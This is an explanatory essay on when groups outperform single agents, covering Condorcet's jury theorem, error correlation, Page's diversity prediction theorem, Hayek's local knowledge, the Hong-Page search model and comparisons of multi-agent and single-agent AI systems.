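# When many minds outdo one: diversity of perspective and division of labour in human and AI groups

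## What it means for a group to outdo a single intelligence

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems by combining what its members know, notice and do. Research on it began with eighteenth-century mathematics (Condorcet published his theorem on majority verdicts in 1785) and now includes psychology, economics, the study of animal groups and work on teams of AI systems. All of this research shares the claim that many separate minds can do better than any one mind. Like the adage that two heads are better than one, this claim does not specify what the group does better or whom it outdoes.

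An agent is any person or AI system that observes, reasons and acts. A single intelligence is one agent whose observations, memory and reasoning all feed one decision process. A group consists of two or more agents with separate observations or memories, whose work someone or something combines into one result. The members need not meet, so a hundred strangers form a group if a statistician averages their guesses.

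### Four claims

The argument for groups bundles together four claims, and any of them can hold where the others fail.

A group can observe more evidence than one individual can, but only if its members look in different places. Four neighbours looking for a lost dog can cover four streets at once if each takes a different street, and one of them may see the dog when the others don't.

A group can also draw on more varied experience. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. Its surgeons and pharmacists have different training. Experience shapes how people approach a problem as well as which facts they know. An agent's perspective is how it represents a problem, and its heuristic is the rule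 it uses to look for a better solution. Two doctors who both know the textbook on back pain may still differ in perspective, if one thinks of posture and the other of nerves, or in heuristic, if one starts with the cheapest test and the other with the most likely cause. Differences between agents in information, perspective or heuristic are called cognitive diversity. Differences of age, sex or origin are called demographic diversity, which may or may not bring cognitive diversity with it.

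*When confidence and competence collide* (2017), a study of online decision-making discussions, argues that more people produce more ideas, which makes it more likely that one of them is excellent. When a sofa jams in a doorway, for example, five people will propose more ways of freeing it than one person would, and somebody may think of unscrewing the legs. More ideas help only if they differ and the group can recognise the good one. The study gives a reason to doubt that groups can do this, because people's confidence often matched their competence badly, and a group that follows its most confident member may drop the better idea.

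Lastly, a group can divide labour more finely. AI Impacts, referring to the essay *I, Pencil*, notes that making a pencil takes a large number of processes, each with skills that would take one person a long time to learn. Dividing labour helps with a decomposable task, one that splits into parts which people can do without waiting for one another. *Working Groups*, a chapter of an open psychology textbook, contrasts painting a house, which several people can do at once in separate places, with moving a piano, which they have to do together. Even painting the house has a coordination cost, which is the time, effort or computation spent assigning, communicating and combining the work.

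### Better than whom?

A group's comparator is whatever its performance is measured against. The usual comparators are the group's average member, its best member, and a single agent given all the group's resources. A quiz team of three shows how much these can differ.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe answer 20 questions by majority vote. Whenever only one of them knows the answer, the other two give the same wrong answer.

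| Who knows the answer | Number of questions | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | right |
| Ana and Ben | 5 | right |
| Ana and Chloe | 3 | right |
| Ana alone | 3 | wrong |
| Ben alone | 1 | wrong |
| Chloe alone | 1 | wrong |
| Nobody | 4 | wrong |

Playing alone, Ana would score 14, Ben 9 and Chloe 7, an average of 10. The team scores 11, one point more than its average member and three fewer than Ana. A fourth player who knew everything the three know between them would score 16, five more than the team.

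The team loses those points because of its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns members' contributions into one answer. If the person who knew the answer could always convince the other two, the same team would score 16. It would then beat Ana and tie with the all-knowing player, which is the best it can do on a test of pure recall. The team's score also depends on what its members know. If all three had studied from the same book, they would get the same questions right and wrong, and no rule could make the team score higher than any one of them. Error correlation is the degree to which agents make the same mistakes on the same cases.

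Psychologists call the first two comparisons weak and strong synergy. Following Larson, *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014) defines weak synergy as the group's score minus the members' mean, and strong synergy as the group's score minus that of its best member. The quiz team has a weak synergy of plus one and a strong synergy of minus three. Real groups show a similar split. In *The Task Space*, a large experiment on team performance, 1,231 people worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had worked alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen person from that pool in 93% of the group conditions, and the best person in 26%.

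Comparing a group with one individual also favours the group for a purely statistical reason: more people means more chances that somebody succeeds. If each person fails on a problem with probability *F*, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *m* people solves it is

*S* = 1 − *F*^*m*.

*Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI* reports that participants solved 73.7% of problems when they worked in groups of three and 56.3% when they worked alone. The researchers warned against reading this as evidence of group superiority, and the formula shows why. If three people each failed independently on 43.7% of problems, at least one of them would solve about 92%. People tend to fail on the same hard problems, so 92% is too high a benchmark, but the groups may still have solved fewer problems than three people working separately would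 have solved between them.

The hardest comparison to arrange is between a group and one person who knows everything its members know, because nobody can give one person the experience of several. *Working Groups* describes an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985) that comes fairly close. Students met in groups to choose between two candidates for student president, one of whom had more good qualities. When every member had read all the facts, the groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time. When the experimenters divided the facts in that candidate's favour among the members, and gave everyone the facts in favour of the rival, only 18% of groups chose correctly, although each group as a whole had the information it needed. Groups discussed the question in both conditions, so the gap measures how much scattering the information worsened their choices, not how a group compares with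 one fully informed person.

"Whole resources" has to include working time as well as knowledge. If the quiz allowed only five minutes for a long written paper, three people writing at once might beat the all-knowing player because they could write more in that time. A fair contest would either give that player three times as long or state that the deadline is part of the task.

### More resources, in separate bodies

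*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examines animal groups, though its principles are meant to cover human societies as well. It explains why a group has an advantage by comparing four kinds of resource available to one individual *i* and to a collective.

| Resource | One individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory information | *I*ᵢ | Σ *I*ᵢ |
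| States (memory and location) | *S*ᵢ | *S*c × Π *S*ᵢ |
| Processes | *F*ᵢ | *F*c + Σ *F*ᵢ |
| Actions | *A*ᵢ | Π *A*ᵢ |

The sign Σ stands for the total across members and Π for every combination of their options. Senses and processing therefore add up. Three pigeons together see everything that any of them sees, which is less than three times what one bird sees if their views overlap. The collective also gains processes of interaction between members (*F*c) and states in how the group is arranged (*S*c), such as who flies next to whom.

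Each added member multiplies the states a group can be in and the actions it can take. If one pigeon can head in any of eight directions, three pigeons have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 joint choices. Joint actions include plans that no lone hunter can carry out, such as driving prey towards a waiting partner. However, the number of options overstates the group's advantage. A flock that stays together uses only eight of its 512 options, and having more options helps only if the group can find the good ones.

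Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish groups that do the same thing better from groups that do something different in kind. Their example of the latter is the golden shiner, a fish that prefers dark water. Each fish detects only the brightness of the water around it, and swims faster in the light. Because the fish stay close together, the slower ones in the shade turn the whole shoal towards the dark. The shoal follows a light gradient, though in simulations of the behaviour no individual fish represents that gradient. A single animal with light sensors spread over the same width might also manage this, so the example shows a group outdoing its members but does not test the third comparator.

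A group's resources, however, are split among separate bodies. One pigeon's brain cannot work directly on a landmark that another pigeon remembers. Members have to synchronise their actions, spend time and energy on signals, divide the task and combine the results, all through channels that carry limited information. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish these coordination problems from cooperation problems, which arise because members may want different things or leave the effort to others. Whether a group's advantages outweigh its difficulties can depend on the task. When ants choose between two nest sites, colonies do better than single ants if the sites are hard to tell apart. Single ants do better if the difference is easy to see, because a colony can amplify a few mistaken early reports.

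The inventory explains where an advantage could come from. It does not predict how much of the advantage a given group will keep.

### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner had put that shortfall into a formula in 1966, and enlarged on it in a book of 1972:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Potential productivity depends on what the task requires, on the members' knowledge, skills and tools, and on how these are spread among them. Process loss is the productivity a group loses through the way its members work together. The quiz team had a potential of 16 and scored 11, so its process loss was 5.

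Estimating a group's potential requires an assumption about how its members' contributions combine. In a tug of war, the potential is the sum of what each person can pull alone. On a puzzle whose answer everyone recognises once they hear it, the potential is the performance of the best member. On a mountain walk where the party stays together, it is the pace of the slowest. A wrong assumption makes a group look more or less wasteful than it is.

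Losses have two main sources. One is poor coordination, as when members of a rope team pull at slightly different moments. The other is lost motivation. Members may try less hard because others are there to do the work, which psychologists call social loafing. The two look alike from outside because the rope moves less than it should in both cases.

In a 1979 experiment recounted in *Working Groups*, Latané, Williams and Harkins separated the loss of motivation in groups from the loss of coordination. They asked people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headsets, so that no one could see or hear the others. Sometimes a participant shouted alone and knew it, sometimes a participant shouted alone but believed that others were shouting too, and sometimes people shouted together in twos or sixes. A lone shouter has nobody to coordinate with, so any drop in volume between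 the first condition and the second had to come from motivation. The further drop from the second condition to the third measured lost coordination. Both losses appeared, and the sound per person fell as the groups grew.

Steiner's formula has no term for groups that exceed their potential. *Working Groups* adds one, process gain, and cites a meta-analysis in which weaker members sometimes worked harder with others than alone. In 1982, Hill reviewed experiments on groups and individuals and found support for process loss and some evidence of process gain.

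### Where the claim enters debates on AI

AI Impacts treats human organisations as a possible precedent for machines that surpass individual people, and lists ways a group might do so. One is aggregation, meaning the volume of work a group can do, as when a large accounting firm completes more audits than one accountant. A second category, "cognitive economies of scale", includes specialisation and teaching, which often takes less effort than finding something out for oneself. The last, "model combination and adjustment", covers people catching one another's mistakes, averages in which random errors cancel, teams that adopt the most credible answer proposed, and markets. AI Impacts supports the list with a handful of older laboratory studies and warns that the analogy is limited, partly because nobody can take a human mind apart into modules and rebuild it.

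The examples tend to compare groups with individuals who are easier to outdo. AI Impacts says that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence, which compares the group with its average member. Its example of a group doing what no single member could is ten therapists seeing ten times as many patients as one, though a single therapist who worked ten times as fast could see just as many.

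The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a much higher standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Those existing systems include companies and scientific communities, so a group that only outdoes its best member falls far short. Bostrom contrasts collective superintelligence with speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

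*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, argues from the speed form that a comparably fast single system should generally match anything a collective can do, without the communication a group needs. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. *Superintelligence 5* allows that a group's diversity of knowledge and approach may be an exception, but adds that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. Whether it would do so is a central question about AI far more capable than people.

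A single-agent system has one reasoning loop and one memory, while a multi-agent system has several that exchange messages. With present AI, researchers can compare the two in a way that is impossible with people, by giving one agent every document the team holds and the team's entire token budget (the amount of text a system may generate on a task, a common measure of its computation). Much published work uses less demanding comparisons, and AI teams have fallen short even in those. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four language models discuss each problem over four rounds and then vote. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, these teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their own best member.

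## Theory: pooling evidence and judgements

Pappu and colleagues' teams voted and still did worse than their best members. Yet in the oldest theorem about groups, the French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a vote can be more accurate than any single voter. The theorem depends on two assumptions about the voters that real groups often don't meet.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

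Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence. Competence means that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half. Independence means that whether one member is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right. If both assumptions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, which rule out ties) and approaches 100%.

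If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a small gain over 60%, and larger groups gain more.

| Members | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
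|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger group is more likely to be right because chance changes its share of correct votes less. In a group of 11, between six and seven members are right on average and a majority is six, so a little bad luck is enough to lose the vote. In a group of 101, about 61 members are right on average and a majority is 51, so the group loses only if at least ten fewer members than average are right, which seldom happens.

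When members are right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority less accurate than a single member. Suppose only 40% of people know that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the rest believe it is Sydney. One person picked at random gives the right answer 40% of the time, while the majority of 101 people picked at random almost always chooses Sydney.

Members who are each barely more accurate than a coin flip can still form a reliable majority, but only in very large numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority is more than 80% accurate with 17 members if each is right 60% of the time, with 71 members at 55%, and with 1,771 at 51%.

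Condorcet's voters are all equally accurate, so a group that beats its average member also beats its best one. When voters are unequal, a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and they err independently, the majority is right 79% of the time. That is better than their average of 70% but much worse than the best member. It would take about 40 of the weaker members, voting without her, to match her accuracy.

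A group that knew who its expert was could follow her, but often nobody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. But it also presents an argument for including people anyway, which is that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may exclude voters who are just as competent.

### When members share their mistakes

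Independence is harder to achieve than competence. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they can still make the same errors because the same things influence them all. Jurors, for example, hear the same witnesses, and they may also share a language and a way of reasoning, or sit in the same hot, noisy room.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's result. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit as well, because ten errors suggest that the evidence they all heard was misleading. If the votes were independent, as Condorcet assumed, the first ten would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

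Dietrich and List prove that when all jurors see the same evidence, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. Extra jurors correct one another's misreadings of the evidence, but they do not help when the evidence itself is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Condorcet's result could hold if jurors viewed the scene from different positions, but each new juror would have to find a new, independent clue.

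Suppose, for example, that three-quarters of cases are straightforward and each member is right on 70% of them, while the rest are misleading and each member is right on only 30%. Members are still right 60% of the time overall, as in the table, and they err independently within each type of case. A majority of 11 is right 71% of the time, close to the 75% in the table. A majority of 101 is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, and no larger group can do better, because a majority that large is almost always wrong on the misleading cases.

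The error correlation between any two members in this example is only 0.125, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A short derivation gives the general effect of such a correlation. Let each of *n* judges make an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and let the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors contains *n* terms of σ², one for each judge, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the judges' average error:

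(σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For *m* independent judges the variance would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0, ten judges count as ten, and with *r* = 1 they count as one. At *r* = 0.3, ten judges count as 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Ten more judges raise the figure only to 3.0, and it never exceeds 1/*r*, about 3.3, however many judges join.

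Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula for this effect to Kish (1965) and uses it to count nine AI judges as about two independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, count ten other AI judges as about 3.5.

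The formula describes how precise the judges' average is, assuming that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. Two invented teams illustrate why. In both, each of the three members answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and every pair has an error correlation of 0.25, so the formula treats each team as equivalent to two independent judges.

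| Who is right | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 24 questions | 42 questions |
| Exactly two | 54 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 54 |
| Nobody | 22 | 4 |
| **Majority right** | **78** | **42** |

Three independent members would get about 65. Team A does better because its members either err one at a time, so the other two outvote the mistake, or all err together, so no correct votes are wasted. In Team B, the two members who don't know the answer usually outvote the one who does. The average overlap between members' mistakes is the same in both teams, so a majority vote's accuracy depends on how the mistakes are grouped as well as on how strongly they are correlated.

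In this theory, cognitive diversity lowers the correlation between members' errors. People who use different information or reason differently are less likely to be wrong on the same cases. The correlation can even be negative, when one member tends to be right where another is wrong. Three judges with *r* = −0.2 are together as accurate as five independent ones.

Discussion before the vote gives each member more evidence, which can raise competence, but it also makes the members' evidence more alike, which can raise the correlation between their errors. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger; this requires experiments on social influence.

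### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, such as next year's sales, a group can average its members' guesses. The political scientist and economist Scott Page uses an identity about such averages that holds for any set of guesses, regardless of the members' competence or independence.

Call the true value θ, each member's guess *s*ᵢ, and the average guess *c*. A member's error has two parts, the distance from the guess to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

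*s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ).

Now square both sides and average over the members. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*s*ᵢ − *c*)(*c* − θ), which averages to zero because the guesses above the mean balance those below it. What remains, after rearranging, is

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Because variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors. The crowd can still be less accurate than its best member, as two cases with a true value of 100 show.

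| Guesses | Crowd's guess | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's squared error | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 125 | 105 | 375 | 350 | 25 | 100 |
| 60, 90, 99 | 83 | 567 | 278 | 289 | 1 |

In the upper row, the guesses fall on both sides of the truth and their errors largely cancel, so the average is closer to the truth than any single guess. In the lower row, every guess is too low. An average cannot be higher than the highest guess, so this one could not be closer to the truth than the guess of 99, and it is also further off than the guess of 90.

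Page applies the identity to seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. For the top dozen picks, the experts' average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the crowd's squared error was 34.4. The best single expert's was 75. Page acknowledges that a crowd will not always beat all its members as this one did, but he concludes from the identity that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability", since the two terms have equal weight in the equation.

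The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega disputes that conclusion in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). He points out that the identity is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and that its two terms both depend on the same guesses. Changing the guesses to raise the variance will therefore usually change the average individual error too, so the crowd's error may rise or fall. In his two-person example, the variance more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes more than forty times larger.

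Adding a fourth member to the crowd that guessed 60, 90 and 99 shows both outcomes.

| Fourth guess | Average squared error | Variance | Crowd's guess | Crowd misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 278 | 83 | 17 |
| 49 | 1,075.5 | 425.25 | 74.5 | 25.5 |
| 151 | 1,075.5 | 1,075.5 | 100 | 0 |

Each newcomer misses by 51, more than anyone already in the group, and adding either one increases the variance. The newcomer who guesses 49 increases the crowd's error by half because he shares its tendency to guess low, while the one who guesses 151 happens to cancel that tendency exactly. A group that does not know the truth cannot tell from the variance alone which newcomer to recruit, though it might be able to tell from their past errors.

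Romaniega also objects to a lecture in which Page told students that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its members are alike as well as mistaken. A crowd with widely scattered guesses can be just as wrong if its members' average error is high enough. Romaniega acknowledges that Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that picking the most diverse group makes even less sense than picking the most accurate individuals, because very high diversity requires a high average error.

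A narrower claim is still true despite the objection. If two crowds have the same average individual error, the one with more varied guesses has the smaller collective error, as the last two rows of the table illustrate. But when a manager chooses between an accurate candidate and an unusual one, her choice can also change the average individual error, so the identity gives her no reason to expect that the unusual one will help.

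### One agent with all the evidence

These results compare a group with its own members. A single agent who knows everything the members know is harder to outperform. In Condorcet's setting, suppose that each of 11 jurors has a private clue that points to the truth 60% of the time, and votes accordingly. The majority would be right 75% of the time, which is better than any one juror but no better than an agent who held all 11 clues and went with what most of them indicated.

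Tran and Kiela (2026) prove in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that such an agent can always do at least as well as the group. They wrote the proof for AI systems, but it covers any team whose members work from the same evidence and pass on messages about it. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full evidence, and *M* the messages from which the team produces its final answer. The team derives *M* from *C*, so any information *M* contains about *Y* must already be in *C*.

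The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, puts this formally:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising, translating or discussing the evidence may preserve or lose information about the answer, but cannot add any.

More information does not by itself guarantee fewer mistakes, so the proof needs a further step. Take any team and any rule by which it turns messages into an answer. An agent with *C* can write the same messages that the team would have written, apply the same rule to them, and make exactly the same errors at exactly the same rate. It can therefore match the team by imitation. It may also have a better method that uses the evidence directly. Writing *P*ₑ for the lowest achievable chance of error,

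*P*ₑ(*C*) ≤ *P*ₑ(*M*).

A team can do worse than a single agent who has all of the team's evidence. For example, suppose three engineers inspect a bridge and vote on whether it is safe. Two of them examine the deck and the railings, find nothing wrong, and vote that it is. The third finds a deep crack in a support and votes that it is not. The bridge passes by two votes to one, although an agent who read all three sets of notes would close it at once. The votes record each engineer's conclusion but not how strong the evidence for it was. If the engineers shared their full notes, the team could do as well as the single agent, which the inequality allows.

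Tran and Kiela present their argument as one about systems with equal token budgets, which obscures the fact that no budget appears in the mathematics. *P*ₑ is the error rate of the best possible method, however much computation that method needs. An agent that imitates a team of five has to do the work of all five. It can do so with the team's total budget, but it may take longer because the five could have worked at the same time. The theorem concerns how accurate an answer the evidence permits, and how well a particular agent reasons from that evidence is a separate question.

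Two further conditions matter more in practice. The single agent must have all the evidence and be able to use it.

If agents gather different evidence, the inequality does not apply to any one of them. Suppose a safe has a two-digit code, and Ana knows one digit while Ben knows the other. Alone, Ana guesses the code one time in ten. If Ben tells her his digit, she can open the safe every time, because she now has evidence she lacked before. The proof would apply again to a third person who knew both digits, so Ana and Ben have an advantage only while no one person knows both. The same is true of differences in experience. If a team's members have different training, their messages draw on knowledge that is not in the shared documents, so an agent with only those documents has less information than they do.

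Tran and Kiela themselves discuss the exception, an agent that cannot use all the evidence it holds. Language models given a very long text can overlook a relevant passage or mistake an irrelevant one for it. They represent this as a degraded version of the evidence, with parts deleted, masked or buried among distractions. The inequality guarantees only that the messages contain no more information than the full evidence. They could contain more than the degraded version, so a team may recover something that the single agent misses.

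Dividing a long document among several readers helps when the gain from closer reading exceeds the loss from summarising. For example, a 100-page file might contain one decisive fact, which a single reader has a 60% chance of noticing. Ten readers with ten pages each would be less tired, and the one with the relevant page might have a 95% chance of noticing it. If that reader then includes the fact in their summary nine times out of ten, it reaches the final decision about 86% of the time. If they include it only six times out of ten, the figure falls to 57%, slightly below the single reader's 60%.

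Even here, the advantage may not require separate minds. One reader could read the file ten pages at a time, rest in between, and keep notes. That would take longer, but the reader could read carefully without having to explain the pages to anyone else. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, single agents mostly matched or beat teams at equal token budgets on questions that required linking several facts.

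### Knowledge that stays where it is

The safe example does not explain why anyone would keep evidence divided among several agents when one agent could collect it all. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked whether one central authority could plan an economy as well as many people who each make their own plans. He argued that much knowledge cannot be collected by a single agent.

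Hayek allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought this was only a small part of the knowledge an economy uses. The rest is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skills are unused, or where there is surplus stock to use in a shortage. His examples of people who make their living from such knowledge include a shipper who fills the empty holds of cargo steamers and an estate agent who knows of short-lived opportunities. On this view, almost everyone has some advantage over everyone else, because each person knows something useful that the others don't.

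A central authority would normally receive this knowledge as statistics, and Hayek argued that statistics leave out what makes it useful. To compile them, officials must combine things that differ in location, quality and other details. A planner who reads that a region has 400 idle machines does not learn that one of them is next door to a factory that needs it today.

Tran and Kiela's inequality applies here too, but this time it counts against the central planner, who works from a summary of the evidence that the person at the factory holds. When a decision depends on local detail, the planner cannot do better than someone at the factory who has that detail and uses it well. Hayek concluded that such decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

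That person has the opposite problem, because he knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was that this person can learn what he needs from prices. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises and people who use tin begin to economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, and the adjustment spreads. Most of the people involved never learn what caused it. The price leaves out nearly all the information about the event, but it still reflects the one fact that users of tin have to act on, which is that tin has become scarcer relative to other things. Missing the rest barely affects their decisions.

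Hayek wrote that one mind with all the information held by a market's members might conceivably have reached the same solution as the market. But he argued that this information never exists in one place. On that view, nobody can assemble the fully informed agent in Tran and Kiela's proof.

Hayek supported this with reasoning and everyday examples rather than measurements, and parts of his argument depend on how people communicate. His objection to statistics applies to totals and averages. A centre that received a separate, up-to-date record of every machine would lose much less information than one that received a regional count. Better records would not remove the difficulty of timing, since an empty hold is useless once the ship has sailed. They would also miss what people fail to report. A warehouse manager, for example, may not think to mention a spare pallet of roof tiles until someone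 asks him to mend a roof. Hayek held that others can benefit from a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to that person or secure his active cooperation.

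## Theory: searching for solutions with different methods

Agents who share all their evidence can still get stuck at different points in a problem if their heuristics differ. If each can continue from where the other got stuck, the pair may reach a solution that neither would have found alone.

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and drew a bolder conclusion. They argued that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a team of the best ones, or in their words that "diversity trumps ability". They compared two teams of the same size, not a team with a single agent.

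### A search on a ring

In their model, Hong and Page arrange the possible solutions to a problem in a ring and give each one a random value, which represents something like the efficiency of an engine design. An agent is an ordered set of step sizes. Agent (3, 1), for instance, looks three positions clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks one position ahead of where it is, then three again, and so on until neither step leads to a higher value. All the agents represent the problem as the same ring, so they share a perspective and differ only in their heuristics.

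The members of a team take turns searching for a solution. The first member improves the starting solution as far as it can, the next member continues from there, and the turns go on until no member can improve the result.

A ring of ten positions is small enough to work through by hand.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 55 | 20 | 35 | 70 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

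Suppose the search begins at position 1. Agent (3, 1) checks position 4, which is worse, and then position 2, which is better, so it moves to 2. It then checks position 5, three steps further on, which is worth 70, and moves there. The positions one and three steps from there are worth only 30 and 60, so it stops.

Agent (1, 3) uses the same two steps in the opposite order. If it takes over at position 5, it finds the same 30 and 60, so the team finishes on 70. Agent (2, 5) would instead look two positions ahead, find the 90 at position 7 and move there. The search would then end, because 90 is the highest value on the ring.

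An agent's ability is the average value it reaches from all ten starting positions. The table gives the averages for each agent and for two teams in which agent (3, 1) goes first.

| Who searches | Average value reached |
|---|---|
| Agent (3, 1) | 75 |
| Agent (1, 3) | 71 |
| Agent (2, 5) | 68.5 |
| Agents (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 75 |
| Agents (3, 1) and (2, 5) | 87 |

Agent (2, 5) is the weakest of the three on its own but the best partner for the strongest agent. Hong and Page conclude that a problem solver's value to a team depends on the other members.

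Even the better team sometimes fails. A search that starts at position 8, worth 60, ends there because the next five positions are all worth less and neither agent can look more than five positions ahead.

### Teams of the best and teams picked at random

Hong and Page simulated this contest on rings of 2,000 positions, each with a value between 0 and 100. Each agent had an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which allows 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 agents. They scored every agent alone, then put the ten best in one team and ten random agents in another. They measured the diversity of two agents as the share of places where their lists differ, so (1, 5, 9) and (1, 5, 11) differ in one place out of three. A team's diversity is the average over all its pairs.

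| Set-up | Best agents: score | Best agents: diversity | Random agents: score | Random agents: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of 10, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 71% | 94.53 | 91% |
| Teams of 20, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 75% | 94.72 | 91% |
| Teams of 10, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 74% | 96.08 | 94% |

These are averages over 50 trials. The best agents resemble one another because on any ring a few step sizes happen to connect good positions, and most of the top agents use them. Larger teams of the best agents had to include more varied ones, which narrowed the gap. Allowing longer steps raised the number of possible agents to 6,840 and widened the gap.

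Diversity had a small effect in one typical run. The best agent scored 87.3 alone, the team of the best scored 93.2, and the random team scored 94.7. Most of the improvement over the best agent came from working as a team, and choosing the members at random added only 1.5 points. The agents also varied little in ability, with even the worst of the 1,320 scoring 84.3, so the random team gave up very little skill for its variety.

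Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulation in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and found a simple reason for the random teams' success. In nearly half the cases, the ten random members had all 12 step sizes between them. Such a team stops only when the next 12 positions are all worse. A single agent with all 12 step sizes could stop only at those same points, so it should do about as well as the team. The group has an advantage because the model limits each agent to three step sizes. Hong and Page acknowledge that their agents cannot learn, and that agents able to learn would have reason to acquire varied methods.

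### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as the logic behind the simulations. It imagines a population containing several kinds of agent, and it needs these conditions:

- There is a limited number of solutions, one of which is the best, and all agents agree on what each solution is worth.
- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and an agent that has stopped gains nothing by searching again from the same place.
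- The problem is difficult, in that every agent fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- The population is diverse, in that for every solution short of the best, at least one kind of agent moves on from it.
- One kind of agent has a higher average score than any other.
- Every kind of agent has some chance of turning up in each random draw, and can turn up any number of times.
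- A team stops only where all its members are stuck.

Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees with probability one that there is a team size, and a larger pool size, for which a random team outperforms a team of the pool's best agents.

The proof first shows that a large random team almost always succeeds. Take any solution short of the best. At least one kind of agent can move on from it, and each draw has at least a probability *m* of picking that kind, where *m* is the chance of drawing the rarest kind in the population. The chance that all *n* members of a random team are stuck there is therefore at most

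(1 − *m*)^*n*,

which shrinks towards zero as the team grows.

The result depends on the team of the best agents losing its diversity as the pool grows. A bigger pool contains more copies of the single best kind of agent, and once there are enough to fill the team, every member is a copy. Copies get stuck in the same places, so the team does only as well as one of them, and even the best agent sometimes fails. Hong and Page explain that exact copies appear because they simplified the proof to a finite number of solutions. In a more general version, they write, the best performers become similar but not necessarily identical.

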